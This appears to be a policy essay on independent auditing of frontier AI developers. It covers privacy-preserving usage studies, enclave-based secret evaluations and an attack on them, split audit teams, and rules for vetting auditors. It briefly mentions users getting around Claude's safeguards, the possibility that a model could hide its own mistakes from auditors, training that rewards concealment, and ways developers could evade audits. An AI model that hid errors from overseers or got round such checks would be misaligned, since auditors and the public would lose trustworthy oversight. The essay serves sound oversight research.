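In spring 2026 Anthropic let METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab study how people use Claude (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without reading any of them.

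A team wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's software then grouped similar answers and discarded any group with too few conversations or users. The team received a short description of each remaining group and its size. Stanford's researchers found that in over half the conversations they studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

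The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The teams could otherwise publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the company used these rights. For each team, Anthropic redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups it reviewed, covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations, and gave brief reasons. It also discarded all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading. It asked the teams to correct some of their descriptions of its tool.

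Little was withheld, and the teams at least knew what was missing. But Anthropic says it withheld descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, which are among the results a safety auditor would most want. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish them, but it could have shown them in confidence to METR, which already handles such material.

Anthropic also kept control of the questions. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed each team's final list before the software ran, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what data to share. Anthropic says it did not steer the studies towards flattering findings, and there is no sign that it did. But the appendix describes no one outside the company to whom the researchers could have appealed if Anthropic had blocked an awkward question.

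Anthropic still chose the researchers, even with this technology in place. It picked groups that had expertise it lacked, and that it already knew and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. That is sensible for a first attempt, but secrecy can't have been the main reason, since the researchers never saw the conversations and so couldn't have leaked them.

The pilot studied people's habits, and its method would be much less suited to finding rare dangers. If Claude had helped four people plan an attack, the group could have been too small to appear in the results. The sample also left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API.

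Another problem is that Claude read the conversations and nobody could open them to check its answers, so errors were hard to catch. Anthropic warned the teams that the tool tends to overstate problems and advised against using it to measure how common a harm is. An auditor who suspected Claude of hiding its own mistakes would have to rely on Claude to report them.

Anthropic paid for the main runs. It found the pilot slow and "resource intensive to run". The partnerships began in February, and only Stanford's full write-up was ready when Anthropic published its account.

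### Confidential computing

Auditors have secrets too. A developer that sees an auditor's test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score better than it should.

Confidential computing can hide each side's material from the other. It uses an enclave, a sealed environment inside a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software inside. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the software they agreed to run.

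Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first use of an enclave to test one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model with another's secret questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Their procedure works like this:

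1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it. The auditor uploads the questions and scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret parts if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
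5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whomever they have chosen.

The real test fell short of this design. Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that the project couldn't easily replace, so some of it wasn't covered by inspection or by the list of approved functions. The auditor, a non-profit called AVERI, knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the procedure is meant to require. The paper, whose authors include staff of both organisations, reports that the test ran but doesn't give Gemini's scores.

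It was still a big advance on the 2024 trial that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In place of real secrets, that trial used GPT-2, which is an old open model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. It took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, and in 2026 legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

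Confidential computing no longer has to slow a language model much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that running a model confidentially on Nvidia's B200 chips reduced its output speed by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% with standard software. One of the models tested had 229 billion parameters, which largely answers Tlaie and Farrell's doubt in 2025 about whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Asad and Grunseid both work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they did not test security.

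The Gemini test ran on a single H100, an older Nvidia chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other chips, while the next generation encrypts both. The largest models need many chips, a setup Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

### Proof that customers get the audited model

A developer could give an auditor one model and sell customers another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. The auditor tests the model in an enclave, which publishes the score alongside a hash of the model. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that its hash matches the published one and stops if it doesn't. Customers can confirm that they are using the audited model without anyone revealing its weights.

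Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expected a version on suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal price, and Asad and Grunseid's results suggest the extra cost could now be much lower.

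The proof covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the developer relaxes a safety filter that runs outside it, the hash still matches. The developer also has to agree to serve its customers from enclaves.

Other approaches are less developed. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it, but they are orders of magnitude slower. An auditor might also detect a swapped model by asking it ordinary questions and comparing the answers, though Brundage and colleagues think researchers need to study the limits of this fingerprinting more rigorously.

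### Attacks on enclaves

Trask and colleagues assume that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to defeat an enclave. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that physical access to the machine can be enough. They built a device for under $1,000 that monitors the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's encryption turns the same data into the same scrambled text each time, so they could work out the key behind Intel's attestations. They could then pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine enclave, even when it ran AI work that was supposed to have Nvidia's protection.

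The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack within weeks of two similar ones on older memory. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors.

A stranger would first have to get into the data centre, so the attack is most useful to whoever runs the building. A developer that hosted the enclave could steal the auditor's questions or fake a result, and an auditor that hosted it could try to steal the model's weights. The two parties could avoid much of this risk by using a data centre that neither controls and accepting attestations only from specific machines there. But weights are worth far more to a thief than test questions, so developers will probably want to host the enclave themselves.

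### Split teams

Some questions can only be answered by someone who reads the secret material. In a split team, one vetted member does this for the others. The whole team first agrees on the questions and on what form the answers can take. The vetted member then reads the material and might report that 3 of the 50 training runs she examined rewarded the model for hiding mistakes. Her colleagues decide what this means, and the team states in the published report who saw the evidence. With this arrangement, a foreign specialist or a well-known critic of the company could do most of the work without seeing any secrets.

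If only one member of an audit team is cleared to read secret material, her colleagues can't check what she read. She could miss something that the team's best expert on reinforcement learning would have spotted, if that expert lacks clearance. A second vetted member who read the same material separately would catch some of these mistakes. A developer or security agency that could reject only one person on the team could also do a lot of damage by rejecting her.

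Partial versions of this already exist. METR's team at Anthropic does not share what it learns with the rest of METR. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted the questions and judged the answers on behalf of a benchmark that many organisations helped design.

Anthropic's pilot used a separate team to check its privacy claims. Specialists at Imperial College London got two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified no one, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. This was an easier job than vouching for hidden evidence, because the specialists worked from results that Anthropic was about to publish.

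### Interviews, unplanned searches and missing evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) argued that regulators inspecting online platforms need evidence of a company's policies, its processes and their outcomes, and that understanding the processes may require interviews with staff. Computational methods are best for examining outcomes. An approved query could count how often a model refused dangerous requests, but it couldn't uncover doubts that an engineer never wrote down.

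Approved code also checks only for what its author thought to look for. METR and Redwood found the gaps in OpenAI's Hugging Face transcripts because they were reading them. A remote audit of the same files might have produced a total without anyone knowing the records were incomplete.

An enclave can prove that a program ran on a particular set of files, but not that the developer supplied every relevant file. Beers and Toner worry that a company could delete a model's logs before an audit. Tlaie and Farrell suggest keeping records that nobody can alter, which would expose a deletion but not an event that the company never recorded.

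### The power to approve a question

Somebody has to check an auditor's code before it runs, because even an average reveals a person's data if the group has only one member. Software can do some of this checking with fixed rules, such as Anthropic's minimum group sizes or the list of approved functions in the Gemini test. A person usually decides the rest. In the deployments of OpenMined's system that Beers and Toner studied, the company that owned the model or data could approve or reject every research question.

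The power to reject individual questions gives a developer finer control than choosing the auditor does. The developer could admit its harshest critic, approve 19 of her questions and reject the twentieth. She would get 19 honest answers, but unless she could publish the rejection, her readers might never learn that she had asked another question. Rejecting a question is also easier to defend than rejecting a person, because the developer can cite a privacy risk or a fault in the code.

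Beers and Toner support these tools but want laws to back research that companies would rather decline. They conclude that AI companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. They are right about questions that a total or a test score can answer, but too optimistic about audits that depend on an engineer's account or on reading an entire training log.

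## Rules that keep vetting from becoming a veto

Even with the best protective technology, someone still decides who audits a developer and what the auditors may ask. Developers and governments have good reasons to reject some people, so workable rules must let them do so without stopping the audit. The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

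Many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory used to choose its auditor and pay the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years at 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

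- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They recorded only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates from chimneys, when 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences between firms can't fully explain the improvement in reporting.

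The regulator was persuaded. In 2015 it issued new guidelines requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can report falsely when the company they audit chooses and pays them, and that the same audit firms can do honest work under different rules. It doesn't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the other changes, or show that any AI auditor has falsified a report.

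Back-checks would also be harder for AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but an AI audit may end in a judgment, such as whether training encouraged a model to deceive people. Two careful teams could disagree about that, and the second team would need the same access as the first.

A central fund could end direct payments from developers to auditors, such as Anthropic's to Accenture, but AI auditors would still have a reason to please developers, because they rely on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe continued access depends on favourable findings. Someone other than the developer would also have to assign the auditors.

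### Nine safeguards

The rules below combine independent assignment with protections from other fields. The time limits are illustrative.

1. A body separate from the developer vets auditors and assigns them.
2. It vets a pool of people before anyone requests an audit.
3. Developers and agencies can object to a person only on grounds from a closed list.
4. They give their reasons in writing.
5. They have three days to object to a vetted person, and silence counts as acceptance.
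6. If they exclude someone, they must accept a substitute with the same skills or offer a protected form of access that answers the same question.
7. An independent panel decides appeals within seven days.
8. The vetting body publishes the number of refusals, delays and conditions.
9. The developer pays a price if it causes access to fail.

### Who vets auditors, and when

A developer that vets its own auditors can use a security check to pick the people it likes. If a separate body does the vetting, the developer can still send it evidence about a nominee, but doesn't make the decision. The body would check work history, conflicts of interest and security practices. It would need money and skilled staff. It would also hold personal files on nearly everyone who audits frontier AI, which would make it a likely target for foreign spies.

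It would also need published standards. Brundage and colleagues point to AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, which includes requirements on independence. AEF stands for AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Transluce's head of governance, according to NPR. Auditors know which conditions they need, but neither they nor developers should have the final say on who counts as independent.

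Vetting a pool of auditors in advance keeps slow checks from using up audit time. It also makes it harder to invent an objection for a particular audit, as the advance lists of inspectors do for chemical weapons inspections.

The pool costs money to maintain, and some of its members will never get an assignment. People change jobs and acquire new conflicts, so the body has to keep checking them. A pool can also become closed to outsiders. If it admits new people only once every three years, a researcher outside it who develops a better test can't use it in an audit until the next intake.

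### Grounds and reasons

A closed list could allow five grounds for rejecting an auditor: a proven breach of confidentiality, a serious conflict of interest, credible evidence of links to a hostile intelligence service, failure to meet the security standard, and a legal bar such as an export rule. Neither criticism of the developer nor an unwelcome conclusion in an earlier audit would be on the list. The Digital Services Act already limits online platforms to two grounds for asking to change a vetted researcher's data request.

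The conflict-of-interest ground needs the most careful drafting. Many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a blanket ban would exclude too many of them. The rule could require vetters to consider whether an auditor's interest is large enough to threaten her independence, and whether selling the shares or staying out of one part of the audit would solve the problem.

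Any closed list of grounds will miss something. For example, a developer might learn that a nominee is under police investigation for stalking one of its engineers, which none of the five grounds covers. A developer should be able to exclude a nominee immediately for an unlisted danger, but the exclusion should expire unless the appeal panel confirms it.

Written reasons for rejecting a nominee make it harder to hide a bad motive. If a developer tells one nominee that her past work for a competitor disqualifies her, and then admits another with the same history, it has to explain the difference. The drawbacks are that lawyers will get involved and that an accusation of leaking can damage a nominee's career even if it is false. The reasons should therefore go to the nominee and the panel, not to the public.

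### Deadlines, substitutes and appeals

Under deemed acceptance, an auditor is accepted if the developer doesn't object within three days, so the developer can't block her by not replying. Acceptance has to include the building pass, laptop and accounts she needs. Otherwise, the developer could accept her and still delay her work by withholding them.

A short deadline can backfire if a nervous official refuses everyone he hasn't had time to check. That is a good reason to run the long check in advance and use the three days only for new information. The official would also have to justify each refusal in writing, so letting the deadline pass would be easier than refusing.

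The duty to accept a substitute protects against the kind of partial veto that Iran used against nuclear inspectors. The audit team should choose the substitute, who needs the same skills as the person she replaces. Otherwise a developer could exclude a reinforcement learning specialist and offer to admit a second expert on company policy instead.

Sometimes an excluded specialist has no equivalent. She could then write the tests for a vetted colleague to run, or examine results on a screen without seeing the underlying files. This would be slower, and she might miss something she would have noticed in the files.

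An appeal is useful only if it is decided before the audit ends. A panel that decides in a week will make more mistakes than one that takes six months, but a decision after the launch would come too late to help the auditor. The panel could consist of a lawyer, a security specialist and an experienced auditor, none of whom works for the developer or the team auditing it. The other auditors would start work while the panel considered the objection.

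The panel's decision should bind the developer, and the panel should also settle disputes about what an audit covers. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments have a section on oversight and dispute resolution. Such a section is sensible in a contract, but the auditor is better protected if someone outside the company makes the final decision.

### Counting refusals

A developer could refuse ten critics over three years and give a plausible reason each time. Published counts of refusals would let outsiders notice the pattern. The counts should also cover delays, conditions and nominees who withdrew after an objection, because a developer can persuade a nominee to step aside without formally refusing them.

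Refusal counts are weak evidence of bias when there are few nominees. Suppose a developer normally refuses 10% of nominees but has refused three of the ten who had criticised it. If it treated critics like everyone else, it would still refuse three or more out of ten about 7% of the time. Three refusals would therefore justify asking questions but wouldn't show that the developer was punishing its critics. Readers might also guess who the three were, because the field is so small, so it would be better to publish totals once a year.

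### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have a settled way of dealing with clients who withhold evidence, a problem they call a "limitation of scope". CPA Ireland gives the example of a company that doesn't allow its auditor to carry out necessary procedures. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of an international auditing standard, requires an auditor to modify her opinion, rather than issue a clean report, if she can't get enough evidence to conclude that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers.

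The South African regulator's copy of the international standard, IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, explains what happens when managers impose the restriction after the auditor has accepted the job:

1. The auditor asks the managers to remove the restriction.
2. If they refuse, she normally takes the matter to the people who oversee them, such as the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
3. If she still can't get it, and the possible errors could be material but confined to part of the accounts, she gives a qualified opinion. This tells readers that the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of what she couldn't check.
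4. If the possible errors could be material and pervasive, she withdraws where that is practicable and legal. Otherwise she issues a disclaimer, which states that she has no opinion on the accounts.

If a retailer won't let its auditor into one warehouse that holds 8% of its assets, she might give a qualified opinion. If it also refuses to show her its bank records and sales ledger, she can't judge the accounts as a whole and is more likely to disclaim an opinion. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, an auditor who has nearly finished may decide to complete what she can, disclaim an opinion and explain the restriction rather than withdraw.

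AI auditors could adopt the same practice. If a developer kept an auditor away from one engineer whose work affected a single safeguard, the auditor could qualify her conclusion about that safeguard. If it withheld the training records she needed to look for hidden aims, she would disclaim any opinion on them. She would state the qualification or disclaimer on the first page of her report, where customers and journalists would see it.

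A dispute between OpenAI and Apollo shows why these rules matter. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

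UA.News reported in November that the agreement limited Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and evaluation periods. Those terms are vague enough that the two sides may sincerely disagree about what they signed. But if Apollo sees only part of one model's training, it will probably have too little evidence to give an opinion on the claims about tests and internal use.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot. A standard disclaimer would make such explanations easier to understand and to compare across audits, and auditors would find it less awkward to issue one if everyone in the field had to.

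### Making a refusal expensive

Companies fear an auditor's disclaimer of opinion because American securities regulators generally don't accept it as meeting the requirement for audited accounts, and a bank may refuse to lend. AI developers have less to fear when an auditor declines to give an opinion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of it.

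The simplest consequence for delaying auditors' access would be to delay the launch by the same amount of time. If a developer had promised auditors 30 days with a model before launch and spent 12 of them arguing about which auditors to admit, the launch would move back by 12 days. This would give the developer a commercial reason to approve auditors quickly. Regulators could reserve fines for deliberate obstruction, and government buyers could refuse to buy a model that auditors had not been able to examine. A similar threat, of delisting from US stock exchanges, got American inspectors into Chinese audit firms.

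Stopping the clock also gives auditors power, because a two-week delay could cost a large developer a great deal of money and an auditor might find reasons to ask for more time. The promise should therefore be for a fixed number of days, and days that auditors lose through their own disorganisation should not count. The developer also shouldn't bear the cost of a delay caused by a government agency.

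### Six nominees and a 60-day check

Suppose an audit organisation nominates six people for a 120-day engagement, about the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. Each has a 10% chance of refusal, and the decisions are independent. The chance that all six pass is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, or about 53%. The chance of losing at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

A gatekeeper that seems lenient, approving nine people out of ten, will break up nearly half of all six-person teams.

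The check takes 60 days, half of the 120-day engagement. If one person fails and her replacement needs the same check, the replacement won't be cleared until day 120, when the work is over. The other five will have worked 60 days each, giving the team 300 of its planned 720 person-days. If the same team had been due to test a model in the 30 days before its launch, the model would have launched before anyone was cleared.

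If the nine safeguards apply to this case, the organisation puts forward eight people, including two reserves, and the vetting body completes the 60-day check before the engagement begins. With the same 10% refusal rate, the chance that fewer than six pass is about 4%.

When the engagement starts, the developer has three days to raise anything new, and it objects to the team's specialist in reinforcement learning. The other five auditors start on day four. The panel decides by the end of day ten, and either the specialist or a reserve starts on day 11. All six positions have lost three days and the specialist's has lost another seven, 25 person-days in total.

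| | 60-day check at the start, one person refused | Nine safeguards, one person challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having fewer than six people | 47% | 4% |
| Person-days of work in a 120-day engagement | 300 of 720 | 695 of 720 |
| Person-days of work in a 30-day window | 0 of 180 | 155 of 180 |

The person-day totals treat a reserve as equal to a specialist, which may be wrong. If only one person on the team understands reinforcement learning, there is still a 10% chance that the team will lose that expertise to vetting. Adding a second reinforcement learning specialist to the pool reduces that chance to 1%.

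The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each member's clearance result is independent of the others'. A government might distrust the organisation, or a nationality that several members share. If the six always passed or failed together, there would be a 90% chance of losing nobody and a 10% chance of losing the whole team. Reserves from the same organisation would then be no help, so at least some should come from elsewhere.

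### A spy among the nominees

One of the six auditors might really work for a foreign intelligence service. The vetting body should try to catch her in the advance check. If the evidence arrives later, the developer or a security agency should be able to suspend her within minutes and argue about the suspension afterwards. A reserve auditor takes her place so that the audit continues.

Most people who look suspicious in vetting will be innocent. Suppose one nominee in 1,000 is a spy, and a check catches 90% of spies but also flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 nominees, it would flag about 100 innocent people and probably the one spy, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be spies. A flag is therefore a poor basis for calling anyone a spy, but it may still justify keeping that person away from a model's weights if an equally good substitute is available.

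The safeguards would therefore protect the audit better than they protect the individual auditor. An auditor could lose an assignment because of a false suspicion, and a quick appeal would correct only some of these mistakes. If a spy passed the check, the developer's remaining protection would be the monitored machines, locked rooms and split teams that it should use with every auditor anyway.

### Reasons that are secret

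An agency may know about a nominee's foreign contact only because it is intercepting that contact's phone calls. If it tells the nominee why it objects to her, it could lose the source. A panel member with the right clearance could read the evidence instead, and a cleared lawyer could argue the nominee's side, as happened in the British case of the immigration officer Tariq. The nominee would get as full a summary as the agency could safely give.

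This is less fair than an ordinary hearing, because the lawyer can't ask her about evidence she isn't allowed to know exists. She might have had an innocent explanation for the phone call.

If the agency refuses to show the evidence even to the panel, the panel should let it exclude the nominee, but require it to accept a substitute at once and record the case as an unexplained refusal. An agency with a genuine source to protect would lose little. One that wanted to stop the audit would need a new secret reason for every substitute, and each refusal would add to the published count of unexplained refusals.

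### A clearance only the executive can grant

Deemed acceptance, which treats an auditor as approved if the government misses its deadline, can't give her a security clearance. Without one, she still can't lawfully read any classified test results the audit needs. American courts are unlikely to help her. In mid-2026, a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took about eight months on average.

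The audit team should separate the classified questions from the others at the start, so that a missing clearance holds up only part of the work. The rules could require the agency to provide a cleared substitute by a deadline, or an unclassified summary of the results. If it did neither, the head of the agency would have to explain the refusal to a legislative committee, as the American defence secretary must after stopping an inspector general's audit. The auditor would then disclaim any opinion on the classified part.

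These safeguards are weakest against a president who is determined to keep auditors out, because they could not override that decision. Congress could write the duties into law, but an administration might challenge them as an intrusion on its control of secrets, and the courts could agree. The safeguards could still stop the government from quietly turning one refused clearance into a cancelled audit, but they couldn't guarantee that anyone outside the government would see the classified evidence.

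### Too few auditors

Random assignment makes sense when dozens of firms can do the work, but when only a few can, a developer could in effect choose its auditor with a single objection. Suppose only three organisations are qualified to look for hidden aims in a model. If one has a commercial relationship with the developer and the developer objects to another, the vetting body would have to appoint the third.

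An objection to a whole organisation should therefore take effect only after the panel approves it, except in an emergency. The vetting body could also combine people from several organisations, or borrow specialists from universities and security-testing companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that alternatives to the usual independence rules may be needed because there are few experts, but they want any departure justified and prominently disclosed. For example, a report might state that one team member used to work for the developer and took no part in judging the project she had worked on.

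These rules are stopgaps. Until more people can do the work, every ground for refusal will exclude someone the vetting body can't easily replace, and the requirement for reserves will often go unmet.

### Objections from developers and security agencies

Developers can object that the panel won't suffer from its own mistakes. It might admit an auditor who later takes a training method to a competitor, and no appeal could undo that loss. This objection is serious enough to justify keeping disputed auditors away from sensitive material until the panel decides, and requiring auditors to carry insurance. But developers already trust thousands of employees with the same secrets, and some of them leave for competitors every year. A vetted auditor on a monitored machine is hardly a greater risk than those employees.

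They may also object that nine rules, a vetting body and a panel are a lot of administration for a handful of audits. That is fair while only a few developers host embedded evaluators. The companies could share one panel and start with the three rules that are easiest to adopt: written reasons, a deadline, and freedom for the auditor to disclose any restriction. They could put these in their next contracts without waiting for legislation.

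Security agencies have a different worry about giving reasons. If a foreign service nominates two of its agents and the vetting body refuses one, the service learns which agent has been exposed. Any clearance system has this problem, but frequent decisions and quick appeals would give the service more chances to probe. Reporting decisions as annual totals and keeping explanations brief would limit what it could learn. An agency could also leave a suspected spy in the pool and arrange with the vetting body never to assign her anything sensitive, but that would require more trust between them than a new institution is likely to have.

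Agencies already make the final decision on who sees classified information, and the safeguards would leave that power with them. Most of what AI auditors want to see, however, belongs to companies. An agency that suspects a nominee should tell the vetting body, but it has a much weaker claim to the final decision when the secret is how a company trained its chatbot, even though it might argue that it will take the blame if a spy gets through.

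The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules could persuade developers with no obligation to admit anyone to host fewer auditors, or none. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and demanding binding appeals now might make it more cautious. Auditors who accept weaker terms may learn things the public would otherwise never hear about, as METR did at Anthropic. They can reasonably take such work while the arrangements are voluntary, provided they can say publicly what they were not allowed to see. A law requiring access would remove the case for accepting weaker terms, because developers could no longer choose to invite nobody.
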